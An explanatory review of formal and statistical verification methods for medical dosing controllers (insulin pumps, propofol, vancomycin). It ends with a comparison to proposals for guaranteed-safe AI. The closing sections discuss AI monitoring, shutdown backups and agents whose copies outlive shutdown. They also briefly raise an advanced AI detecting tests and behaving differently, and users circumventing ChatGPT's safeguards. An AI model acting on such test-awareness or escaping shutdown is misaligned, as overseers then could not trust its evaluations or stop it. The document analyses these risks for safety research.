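A violation in simulation may come from a real defect in the controller, from inputs that would never occur together, or from a patient model that behaves unlike a person. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues thought sensor noise was probably the most important cause of the violations they found. Their search could choose any error up to 20 mg/dl in either direction at each reading, so the error could jump by 40 mg/dl from one reading to the next. They planned to replace these errors with patterns based on clinical comparisons between sensors and laboratory instruments. If a violation disappears when engineers rerun the simulation with realistic errors, the original input was probably implausible.

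Engineers can also rerun a simulated night that failed, changing one input at a time. If the violation remains with a perfect sensor but disappears with a correct meal dose, the wearer's dose caused it. Engineers then have to decide whether the controller should have compensated. Kushner and colleagues describe a way to automate this analysis, but warn that it can require too much computation to be practical.

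Engineers can check whether the simulated patient is implausible by rerunning the night on a different patient model. The 2017 study's model lacked the glucagon response included in the newer UVA/Padova version, so some of its glucose lows may have been deeper or longer than real ones. If the search also chooses the patient's parameters, engineers can check how far those parameters are from the average of a virtual cohort, although a patient far from the average may still exist.

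Even a violation that survives these checks may not be a defect. In the study's summary of the controller's rules, the pump can restart once the predicted glucose reaches 70, whatever the current level. A patient at 65 whose glucose is rising could trigger the first violation even with a perfect sensor. Restarting might be reasonable, because insulin takes about 20 minutes to start working, and glucose may have recovered by then. A doctor has to decide whether the software or the requirement is wrong.

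### When the search finds nothing

If a falsifier finds no violation, whether the controller is safe remains unknown. If the 2017 study drew each sensor error independently and took readings every five minutes, the chance that its 750 nights included even one hour with all twelve readings more than 10 mg/dl too high was about one in 200. A badly calibrated sensor could easily produce such an hour.

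The limit of 20 mg/dl also excludes larger errors that occur. The FDA's accuracy rule allows some readings to be off by more than 20%, which is more than 40 mg/dl when the true level is 200 mg/dl.

A search that finds no violation still shows designers the worst night it found, which may suggest where the safety margin is small. Uniform sampling also lets them estimate statistically how rare violations are among the scenarios it draws from. A guided search does not directly allow this, because its optimiser selects for unusual scenarios.

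More realistic models make each simulation slower and increase the number of cases to try. In 2019, Kushner and colleagues concluded that formal specification and verification remained "mostly irrelevant" to the development of artificial pancreas controllers.

### Models built from patients' own nights

Kushner, Bortz and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, replaced the physiological equations with simpler models fitted to individual patients. They used records from 50 people, with 40 nights each, from a trial of the predictive pump shutoff system. One model for the first patient's first night predicts glucose half an hour ahead:

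G(t + 30) = 0.81 G(t) + 0.29 G(t − 30) − 10.98 IOB(t − 30) + error

The error can take any value from −41.5 to 39.9. If glucose is 120 now and was 110 half an hour ago, when one unit of insulin was active, the model predicts a level between 77 and 158. The researchers combined several such models, which predicted glucose different distances ahead, and kept only the values that fell within the range of every model.

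Because the equations are linear, an optimisation program can calculate the highest and lowest glucose that a PID controller could produce at each step over five hours. This reachability analysis covers every sequence the models allow, so unlike a search that finds no failures, it can prove that glucose in the models stays between 70 and 180.

The researchers used it to improve the controller's tuning. Doctors normally set K_p by dividing the patient's daily insulin dose by 135, then adjust it by trial and error, sometimes for months. This starting value kept the predicted range safe for only some patients. The researchers derived a new rule that they predict would improve control for 82% of patients (83% in another passage).

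The later review gives larger average changes, with time in range rising from 15% to 85% and time below 70 mg/dL falling from 85% to 15%. Patients on a commercially viable controller would not spend 85% of the night with low glucose, so these figures probably describe worst cases that the models allow.

The models are also based on little data about the most dangerous nights. The researchers left out nights on which a patient needed carbohydrates to treat a low, because the records did not include the amount eaten. They also removed the first three hours of each night to avoid the effects of dinner. The patients had used a different controller, so the records do not show how they would respond to the PID controller's doses.

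### Monitoring the device in use

Some failures are too rare to appear in a search or a clinical trial. Cameron and colleagues therefore also recommend runtime monitoring, in which a program checks requirements while the patient is using the device. A monitor can work from the patient's readings without a patient model, but it has to judge a requirement before the night is over.

One solution is to calculate the range of scores still possible. Suppose glucose may be low for at most 30 minutes in any three hours. If it has been low for 20 minutes and five minutes of the window remain, the total can reach at most 25 minutes, which is within the limit. In *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, the score likewise becomes positive once too little of the signal remains to violate the limit on lows. Other monitors are meant to warn earlier by predicting hazards, and *Data-driven Design of Context-aware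 Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) proposes using data to design them.

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) adds probabilities to account for sensor error. Its tool learns the distribution of errors from pairs of true and measured values. For each new reading, it draws many possible true values and scores them to estimate the probability that the requirement holds. Suppose the sensor reads 78 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. An ordinary monitor reports a margin of 8 above the limit of 70, while a probabilistic one reports a 16% chance that the patient is already below it.

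Quansah and Bonnah include an insulin pump model among their test cases and emphasise speed. Their tool checked a simple requirement on 100,000 samples in 8 milliseconds, compared with 280 for an established monitor. At one glucose reading every five minutes, 100,000 samples cover almost a year, so either tool is fast enough for diabetes. The model of sensor error probably matters more than speed. The published method draws errors from one fitted distribution and does not describe how an error in one reading affects the next, so it may underestimate the danger from a sensor that reads too high for an hour.

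A correct warning can also come too late for the pump to help. Insulin has its greatest effect 75 to 90 minutes after delivery, so the wearer may have to wake up and eat sugar.

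## Guarantees for every patient and guarantees for most patients

A search that finds no dangerous night does not show how many dangerous nights exist. Manufacturers who want to claim more can make either a worst-case claim or a statistical one. A worst-case claim covers every patient in a defined set, so engineers have to know which patients are possible. For example, a manufacturer might claim that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dl for any parameter values within given ranges. A statistical claim concerns a patient drawn at random from a population, such as a claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails at most 1% of these patients. Engineers then have to know how common each kind of patient is.

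### Following a whole set of nights at once

Reachability analysis can prove worst-case claims about continuous models. While an ordinary simulation follows one glucose curve, a reachability tool starts from a set of states and calculates, for each short interval, an enclosure that contains every state the system could reach. The enclosures form a tube through time, and if the tube never touches the unsafe region, neither does any curve inside it. To cover different patients, engineers can treat each uncertain parameter as an extra quantity that starts anywhere in its range and never changes.

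Chen and colleagues applied the tool Flow* to their controller, which switches between preset insulin rates. The simulated patient ate 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate and started with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dl, and each sensor reading could be wrong by up to 10 mg/dl. Every five minutes for 12 hours, Flow* compared the possible readings with the controller's thresholds. When the readings fell on both sides of a threshold, it split the set of possible states and followed each part with its own insulin rate. It then merged the parts into one box to limit their number, which made the computed bounds looser.

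Chen and colleagues proved that glucose stays above 70 with one choice of insulin rates. They could not rule out a rise to 300, although no simulation got that high. With higher rates, they proved in about four minutes that glucose stays above 70 and below 300. Neither choice met the requirement that glucose lie between 70 and 180 around waking.

These proofs cover many nights for one patient, because the model used a single published set of patient parameters. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study of glucose control during surgery that covered ranges of patient parameters but left out meals and sensor noise. *Linearization based Safety Verification of a Glucose Control Protocol* attributes the difficulty of such proofs to the nonlinear equations and to how widely the parameters vary.

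*Robustness of Safety for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) reports that calculating the reachable drug concentrations in a linear anaesthesia model with two uncertain transfer rates between compartments took only 0.32 seconds. It also shows which of the two rates mattered more and estimates how wrong the patient's recorded weight could be before the concentration in the blood might leave the safe range. Results like these help engineers decide what to measure most carefully.

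### What one slow patient costs everyone else

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, do without the tube calculation. They designed an insulin controller for the minimal model and derived inequalities that, if they all hold, keep glucose within limits for every patient whose parameters lie in given ranges. In the notation used earlier for the minimal model, their condition at the lower limit L is

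S_G (G_b − L) > R L

Here S_G takes its smallest permitted value, and R is the strongest insulin effect that can remain when glucose reaches L. By then the controller's demand for insulin has fallen to zero, so R comes from insulin already delivered. The left side is how fast the body raises glucose by itself, and the right side is how fast the remaining insulin lowers it.

Suppose S_G is at least 0.02 per minute, the resting level is 120 mg/dl and the limit is 70 mg/dl. At the limit, the body raises glucose by at least 1 mg/dl per minute, so R must stay below about 0.014 per minute. Adding a patient with an S_G of 0.01 to the set halves that bound to about 0.007. The controller then has to keep the insulin effect below the lower bound in every patient, including the many who could safely tolerate more.

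The theorem also holds only if the estimation error stays within a limit, because the controller measures only glucose and has to infer the insulin quantities. Singh and colleagues set the limit at three standard deviations, as calculated by a filter that uses population-average parameters. Even if the filter calculates that deviation correctly, a normally distributed error exceeds the limit about once in 370 estimates, and a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 estimates a day. Their guarantee for every patient therefore depends on a statistical assumption. Their equations also omit the delay as insulin passes from under the skin into the blood. They tested the controller on a more detailed simulator, but the theorem does not extend to it.

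### Impossible patients and missing patients

Separate ranges for each parameter form a box that includes every combination, however unlikely. Real patients tend to cluster around the middle, in a shape closer to an ellipsoid. With two parameters, an ellipse that just touches the sides of the box fills 79% of it. With ten, the ellipsoid fills about 0.25%, and almost all the rest consists of patients who are extreme in several ways at once. Correlations between parameters shrink the ellipsoid further. A controller that must protect all these patients, who are unlikely to exist, may be too conservative to help real ones, or there may be no controller that passes verification.

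The same box can also be too small. If each range covered 99% of people and the 26 parameters of the diabetes simulator varied independently, 23% of people would fall outside at least one range. Widening the ranges would include these people, but also many more impossible combinations of parameters. An ellipsoid fits better than a box, but constructing one requires measurements of how the parameters vary together.

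Some theorems apply to every patient. *Formalization of Biological Circuit Block Diagrams for formally analyzing Biomedical Control Systems* (Rashid, Abed and Hasan, 2025) uses the theorem prover HOL Light to analyze a model of fluid moving between a dialysis patient's trunk and arms. Its theorem holds for all positive transfer constants, so no patient's values fall outside its scope. But the theorem only gives a formula relating the two fluid volumes, and does not establish a safe limit on how much fluid the machine may remove. The printed formula also has 1 in the numerator where the paper's equation gives the trunk-to-arm constant, so either the formula is misprinted or the formal model differs from the equation.

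### Ten models of blood pressure under anaesthesia

Using a list of models fitted to real people avoids including patients who could not exist. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues used ten such models in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018). Each model describes how the anaesthetic propofol lowers blood pressure in one of ten at-risk patients, and each has a set of states from which some infusion rate keeps the pressure within bounds. A controller that has to be safe for all ten models must keep the patient's state where the ten sets overlap.

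Sometimes no concentration suits every patient. If one patient needs a drug concentration between 2 and 5 units and another between 4 and 8, only 4 to 5 suits both, and if a third needs at least 6, no concentration suits all three. A single patient's needs can also conflict. Yousefi and colleagues cite a study of 12 people aged 70 to 85 in whom propofol reached half its maximum effect on blood pressure at about 2 micrograms per millilitre, but reached half its maximum effect on consciousness only above 7. Anaesthetists usually add an opioid, which greatly reduces the propofol needed for unconsciousness.

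The system built by Yousefi and colleagues narrows the list of patient models during the operation. It compares the measured blood pressure with each model's prediction and discards any model that is wrong by more than 17%. They call this falsification, but they mean rejecting a patient model, not searching for a controller failure. In their clinical examples, the first few minutes of data were enough to discard outlying models, and the system could then stop guarding against patients unlike the one being treated.

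Uncertainty in those first minutes matters because low blood pressure is common just after anaesthesia begins. The 17% limit is also the largest error the researchers found in the same ten patients. An eleventh could deviate more, and the system might then discard the model that describes that patient best. Yousefi and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to assume the patient matches one of the ten. If the measurements ruled out all ten, staff would at least have a clear sign that the proof did not apply.

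### Three hundred patients without a failure

Statistical model checking replaces the proof over all parameter values with random sampling. Engineers draw virtual patients independently from a distribution, simulate each one with the controller, check every run against the specification and calculate what the number of failures implies about the failure rate.

Suppose 300 patients produce no failure. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of that result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

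q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate is therefore at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same for five parameters or fifty, and it works with the controller's real code. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 patients without a failure. Estimating an unknown rate to within one percentage point, at the same confidence, takes up to about 18,400 patients, according to the general bound that Quansah and Bonnah use in their tool SENTIL.

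The choice of formula slightly affects how often an interval contains the true rate. When Quansah and Bonnah tested two common ways of calculating 95% intervals from 100 samples, the approximate Wilson intervals contained the true rate in as few as 93.6% of trials, while the exact Clopper-Pearson intervals always contained it in at least 95%. The calculation for 300 patients uses a one-sided version of the exact method.

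### The error that more simulation cannot remove

The 1% bound applies to the virtual population. To carry it over to real patients, engineers need to know how far apart the two populations are. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Controller failure is one such event. If the distance is 0.05, the real failure rate can exceed the virtual one by up to five percentage points:

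0.0099 + 0.05 ≈ 0.06

The bound is now 6%. Simulating 30,000 patients without a failure would reduce the first term to 0.0001, but the total would still be just over 5%.

Engineers cannot determine the 0.05 from a simulator alone. Comparing parameter values would show whether the cohort has the right mix of patients, but would miss errors in the equations that all the virtual patients share. Comparing whole nights would include those errors, but would require recordings of many real patients using the controller. Engineers could also use such recordings to count failures directly, and 49 randomly chosen patients without a failure would support a 6% bound without a simulator.

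SENTIL can also estimate the probability of very rare failures. It simulates in stages and copies the runs that come closest to failing, so it spends more of its computing time on dangerous cases. In a test on vehicle collisions with a probability of one in ten million, this took 8.3 seconds instead of 4,200. For an insulin controller, an estimate that small would mean little, because the uncertainty about the patients is several percentage points.

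### Calculating with random meals

Some methods combine proof with probability. The tool presented in *ProbReach* (2014) accepts parameters with a known distribution, such as meal size, and parameters with only a known range, such as a controller setting. It calculates an interval guaranteed to contain the probability of failure. If it proves that values with a total probability of 3% lead to failure, and can't prove either outcome for another 2%, the probability of failure lies between 3% and 5%. Finer calculation narrows the interval, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A faster mode uses sampling, so its interval holds only at a stated confidence level.

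Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, used both modes to design insulin controllers. Their simulated patient ate three unannounced meals a day, averaging 40, 90 and 60 grams of carbohydrate, and glucose had to stay between about 72 and 288 mg/dl. With the sampling mode, they found settings that gave a 19.6% to 24.6% probability of leaving that range, at 99% confidence. A constant insulin rate failed at least 97% of the time. The search took about 26 hours of computing time.

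Although the failure rate was one day in five, glucose never fell too low in 1,000 simulated days, and it rose too high only briefly after the largest meal. Shmarov and colleagues also used the formal mode to obtain a worst-case result, that glucose stays in range for 12 hours after any first meal of up to 88 grams. With the constant rate, the limit is 69 grams.

Only the sizes and times of the meals were random. The patient's parameters were fixed, and the controller read blood glucose directly, without sensor error. The probabilities therefore cover only variation in one patient's meals, and cannot show how many patients the controller would fail.

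### Paying for tuning, and learning from past errors

The 1% bound from 300 patients assumes that engineers fixed the controller before they drew the sample. If they tuned it until all 300 were safe, the result looks better than it is. The scenario approach calculates by how much. For a controller with d adjustable settings that satisfies N sampled patients, the failure rate exceeds ε with a probability of at most

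Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients from N. With 300 patients and the three settings of a PID controller, the 95% bound rises from 1% to about 2.1%. With 20 settings it is about 9%. The formula requires a convex design problem, in which any blend of two acceptable settings is also acceptable. Glucose controller design problems are rarely convex, so engineers need more complicated versions of the theorem or a new set of patients for the final test.

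Conformal prediction can put a margin of error around any forecast, however inaccurate the model. For a program that predicts a patient's lowest glucose of the night, engineers compare its predictions with the outcomes for 99 patients and list how far each prediction was too high. If a hundredth patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest on the list. If that value is 22 mg/dl and the program predicts a low of 95, the controller can plan for a low of 73.

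The method works without a correct model of physiology, but only if the new patient resembles the earlier ones. Margins calculated from healthy adults may be far too narrow for children or for someone with a fever. If the new and earlier patient populations are 0.05 apart in total variation distance, the chance that the margin is wide enough can fall from 95% to 90%. The 95% is also an average over patients, so the margin may be wide enough every time for most people but too narrow every time for a few.

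### SENTIL's insulin case

Quansah and Bonnah set a strict requirement for a controller in the 2013 version of the UVA/Padova simulator. Glucose had to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dl for 24 hours with a probability of at least 99.9%, and the probability of falling below 60 had to be under 0.1%. They spread 1,000 combinations of values evenly over plausible ranges of seven quantities, including insulin sensitivity, body weight and sensor noise. The check took 4.3 minutes.

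Glucose exceeded 180 mg/dl after meals with a probability of 4.3% in patients who absorb carbohydrate quickly and for whom one unit of insulin lowers glucose by more than 180 mg/dl. Quansah and Bonnah reduced the controller's proportional setting from 0.05 to 0.038 units per mg/dl and report that this restored safety across the whole parameter space.

That conclusion goes further than the sample allows. Even 1,000 independent patients without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, three times the permitted 0.1%. The method also spread its samples evenly over the ranges instead of drawing them independently from a population, so a rare kind of patient counted as much as a common one, and the results are not failure rates among real people. The correction is also surprising, since a lower proportional setting normally delivers less insulin when glucose is high. The case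 is better evidence that the tool can quickly locate a troublesome group of patients than that the new setting protects them.

### Who bears the remaining risk

The same failure rate can reflect very different risks to individual patients. Suppose a controller fails on 0.1% of all nights. If every patient has the same independent risk each night, about 31% will have at least one failure within a year, and 97% within ten years. But the rate would also be 0.1% if one patient in a thousand had a failure every night and the others never did. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by simulating many nights for each virtual patient, but only if the cohort includes a patient with that vulnerability.

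A random sample can miss a small group of patients for whom the controller always fails. If that group makes up 0.5% of the population, 300 random patients will include nobody from it about 22% of the time. Sampling each known group separately helps, but multiplies the work. If tests on 100 virtual patients in each age group of the UVA/Padova cohort find no failures, they support an upper bound of only about 3% on the failure rate in each group. Engineers also have to know which groups to look for, and the most vulnerable group may not have been identified yet.

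### When a fallback makes the worst case affordable

Statistical claims are useful for deciding whether a device is better than existing treatment. For example, a controller that fails 1% of patients may be a great improvement on manual dosing that fails 5%. A worst-case proof cannot be used to make that comparison, and a design that must work for every conceivable patient may never reach the people it would help.

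Worst-case guarantees are better suited to irreversible harm. They protect every patient in the proven set, however unusual, and the protection does not weaken over repeated nights of use. Engineers need limits on how late people might eat or how badly they might misjudge a meal, but not data on how often they do so. It is difficult to find a set wide enough to include everyone and a controller that still works well across it.

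A fallback action can ease that difficulty. Shmarov and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture as an alternative to their own method. In this architecture, an advanced controller runs until the system is at risk of becoming unsafe, and then a simpler, already certified controller takes over. The worst-case proof has to cover only the simple controller and the moment of switching, while statistical evidence is enough for the advanced controller's everyday performance.

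This works well if one simple action is safe for almost anyone and takes effect quickly. Stopping an opioid pump nearly meets these conditions, provided it happens early enough. Stopping an insulin pump late may not prevent low glucose, and stopping it for long risks ketoacidosis. The proof must therefore cover how early the pump stops and when it must start again, both of which depend on the patient.

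In anaesthesia, a clinician can be the fallback. Yousefi and colleagues expect outlying patients to reach the safety limits, at which point the system holds the drug within bounds and leaves the decision to the clinician. This is practical because outliers are rare and an anaesthetist is already in the room. At home at night, the patient has to respond, and someone whose controller wakes them twice a week may switch it off.

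## What this experience implies for verified AI systems

The controllers discussed so far mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, and each acts on a single patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for comparable guarantees for AI systems that learn their behaviour from data and act on much larger environments, such as homes, power grids or the world economy. It argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in such systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

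### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

The proposal has three parts, and each has a counterpart in medical devices:

| Part | Purpose | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect its environment | A patient model, such as the random heart or the minimal model of glucose |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | "Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dl" |
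| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification in the world model | A model checker such as UPPAAL or a theorem prover such as PVS |

The result is a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The world model must include every effect that matters to the specification, over-approximating where feasible.

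Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 1 is a machine-learned simulator that nobody can interpret. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

The pacemaker proofs suggest that Level 5 limits what can be studied. The unrestricted random heart comes close to Level 5, but to study endless-loop tachycardia, Jiang and colleagues had to add claims about how hearts behave, which brought the model nearer to Level 3.

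One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. Its world model would include "a model of the human body". By comparison, the UVA/Padova simulator needs 26 adjustable parameters for glucose alone, and its developers claim it is realistic for a single day.

### A neural network that doses an antibiotic

The existing systems closest to the proposal are learned controllers that choose drug doses. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. The patient model has one compartment and a delay while the body absorbs each dose.

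Sirman and colleagues wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however long the treatment lasts. Reachability tools cannot do this, because their approximation errors accumulate. The team instead found a condition on a single dose:

c + P ≤ C_safe

Here c is the concentration when the network chooses the dose, P is the most the new dose can add, and C_safe is the limit. If each dose peaks before the next one is due, the drug left from earlier doses can only decline. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

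The team proved this reasoning correct in the theorem prover Rocq. They used Marabou, a neural network verifier, to check the condition for all inputs within stated ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89. Marabou can handle the condition because P is proportional to the dose.

The guarantee depends on the absorption rate, elimination rate and volume that somebody enters for each patient. Suppose the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the current level is 12. With an entered volume of 50 litres, an absorption rate of 1 per hour and an elimination rate of 0.1 per hour, a dose of about 517 milligrams is calculated to add 8 milligrams per litre, which just reaches the limit. If the patient's volume is actually 40 litres, the same dose adds 10 and takes the level to 22. Measuring the concentration before every dose stops this error from accumulating, but the error can recur with each dose.

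The patient model also describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem as printed covers only the drug from the network's doses, not any already in the blood at the start, although the same argument could be extended to include it.

Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A network that gave almost no antibiotic would pass the safety check. The study is good evidence that engineers can connect a proof about a neural network to a proof about a drug model over unlimited time, but it provides no evidence that the drug model fits patients.

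### Learned insulin controllers and safety filters

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and "safe" versions also penalise it for breaking safety limits during training. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether that safety carries over to new patients. They trained eight such algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals, using one virtual patient for each age group and type of diabetes, then tested them on nine others.

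For seven of the algorithms, time in the target glucose range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower in new patients than in the training patients. One of them kept the training patients in range 87% of the time and the new ones 77%. The eighth algorithm performed badly on both groups, keeping them in range less than 40% of the time.

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter, which they call a shield. A second neural network predicts how glucose would respond to each likely recommendation over the next two hours. If it predicts a level below 80 mg/dl, the shield makes the controller less likely to choose that recommendation. They proved that if the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dl with probability at most α, a recommendation the shield permits keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dl with probability at least 1 − α.

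That guarantee is weaker in practice because the shield discourages risky recommendations without forbidding them. Kwon and colleagues also turn off its predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there made it overreact, so the theorem does not apply to a patient already in or near hypoglycaemia.

The theorem also doesn't account for a selection effect. Suppose the predictor makes a large overestimate for 5% of recommendations, and the shield permits 20% of recommendations. The overestimates could all be among the permitted ones, because an overestimate makes a dangerous dose look safe. Up to 25% of the permitted recommendations could then be unsafe.

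The shield still helped in simulation. For pump users with type 2 diabetes, it raised time in range by about 14 percentage points with two of the better algorithms. For type 1 diabetes, the gains average 4.5 points in the published table, but the text gives 6.08.

The training and test patients were all simulated with equations from the UVA/Padova family, and the predictor learned from the same simulator. Changing the parameters alone therefore caused the drop of about 10 points. Real patients may also depart from the equations, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

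*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a similar filter that uses conformal prediction to decide when to reduce or reject a dose. In the UVA/Padova simulator, it cut the risk of hypoglycaemia by more than 60% compared with other learned and model-predictive controllers. Its margins also come from simulated patients.

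### What a narrow interface makes possible

Dalrymple and colleagues mention medical devices as an example of rigorous certification, but they do not compare a patient with the environments in which AI systems act. The comparison matters because those environments often lack several features that made the medical proofs possible.

A pacemaker senses only the times of electrical events, so a model that allows any sequence of times covers every input it could receive. Proofs about some AI systems can also cover every possible input. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices through a separate program that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £10,000. Engineers can prove that the limit holds whatever the agent does and whatever messages it receives, provided it has no other way to move money. They don't need a model of the agent, the staff or the suppliers, just as a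 proof about a PCA pump's dose limit doesn't need a model of the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several guarantees of this kind, including that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials and that DNA synthesisers cannot make certain pathogens. The medical evidence supports their argument that such partial successes would be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail.

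But an agent that stays within a payment limit can still pay a fraudulent invoice. To prove that it never does, engineers would have to describe how staff and suppliers behave. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, similar to how the random heart models a heart. If the set includes everything a person could do, the proof fails, because an employee could approve a forged invoice. Engineers could exclude that behaviour by assuming that staff check every invoice, and the proof might then succeed, but the assumption may be false.

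The agent could even make this assumption false. Staff who have seen the agent process a thousand invoices correctly may stop checking its work, much as nurses may check a patient less often when the pump has an automatic interlock. The agent's past behaviour then changes the inputs it receives, just as a pacemaker's pulses change what the pacemaker senses in endless-loop tachycardia.

An agent that runs code on an open network has many more channels, and engineers may not know them all. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A system that influences a whole society has no small set of inputs and outputs to enclose.

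### Whether stopping is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system to take over if it is. They also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. An opioid pump's limited-time permission to infuse works on the same principle.

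Stopping a device protects the patient only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. The proof by Singh and colleagues requires, among other conditions, that the body clear insulin quickly enough, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Similarly, a company's AI agent cannot take back a customer list it has published. If it has copied a program to other computers, turning off the original may not stop the copies.

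Engineers have an advantage over doctors because they can often slow their own systems down, whereas nobody can redesign a patient to deteriorate more slowly. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a second, each for £50, and a monitor takes four seconds to detect a fault and stop the agent. The company loses £20,000. If the payment system accepts only one payment a second, the company loses £200.

This works less well once other people depend on the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that turning off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. A power grid needs a backup that can keep balancing supply and demand. If much of an economy relies on an AI system, nobody may know what its safe state is.

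One worry is that an advanced AI system could detect a test and behave differently during it. A patient's body doesn't pose this problem, because it can react in ways doctors don't expect but doesn't try to mislead a monitor.

### Measuring the environment, and being proved wrong by it

Diabetes researchers could base their virtual patients on measurements of real people. Similarly, a company whose agent handles a narrow task, such as refund requests, can use a random sample of past requests to estimate how often the agent makes a mistake.

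The estimate may not stay accurate, because customers can learn which stories get a refund. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The researchers say developers should assume that using powerful AI will create new situations, so a sample from before deployment may not represent what comes after. Larger environments, such as whole societies, are even harder to sample because nobody can draw 300 of them at random.

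Trials with patients can also show that a model is wrong before many people rely on it, as closed-loop trials did with the 2008 UVA/Padova simulator. Staff were present to treat the participants, and a trial could stop without affecting anyone else. A company can run a similar pilot on a few invoices, with a person checking each one. Engineers can sometimes test a system on an isolated copy of a network, although the copy may lack the real network's users and attackers. Nobody can make a test copy of a society, and testing a system on a whole society means deploying it.

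Dalrymple and colleagues answer worries about inaccurate models by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. In a simple case, suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then meets the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the system acts every five minutes, this gives about 90% for a year. But ε is hard to find. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent steps without a model error, or more than 28 years of data from one such system. They could collect the data faster from many identical systems, but the calculation assumes that the environment stays the same.

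### The sceptics and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

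Dickson doubts that anyone could model the environments that matter most. In 2022, a leading simulation of a very simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would be just as hard, since mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly calls the biological models that some proposals need "wildly past the state of the art". He supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

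A commenter on Dickson's article objects that the proposals are often narrower than this. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require a simulation of the human body. The random heart, which has no cells, supports this objection. Dickson is right, however, that a narrow proof leaves out most of the possible harm. A synthesiser that cannot make any listed pathogen may still make a dangerous unlisted one.

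Dalrymple and colleagues make two broader replies. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because reviewers can then challenge those assumptions. But modellers may not notice every assumption they make. For example, Jiang and colleagues' model of a healthy heart left out backward conduction.

The other reply seems weaker. It holds that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be acting in a world predictable enough to model. But a verifier has to account for every plan the system might choose, while the system needs to predict the results of just one plan that works. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

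Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The pacemaker that passed its checks in UPPAAL but failed seven exact timing requirements on a circuit board shows that the two can differ even when nobody is cheating. A user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all.

### ARIA's programme since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

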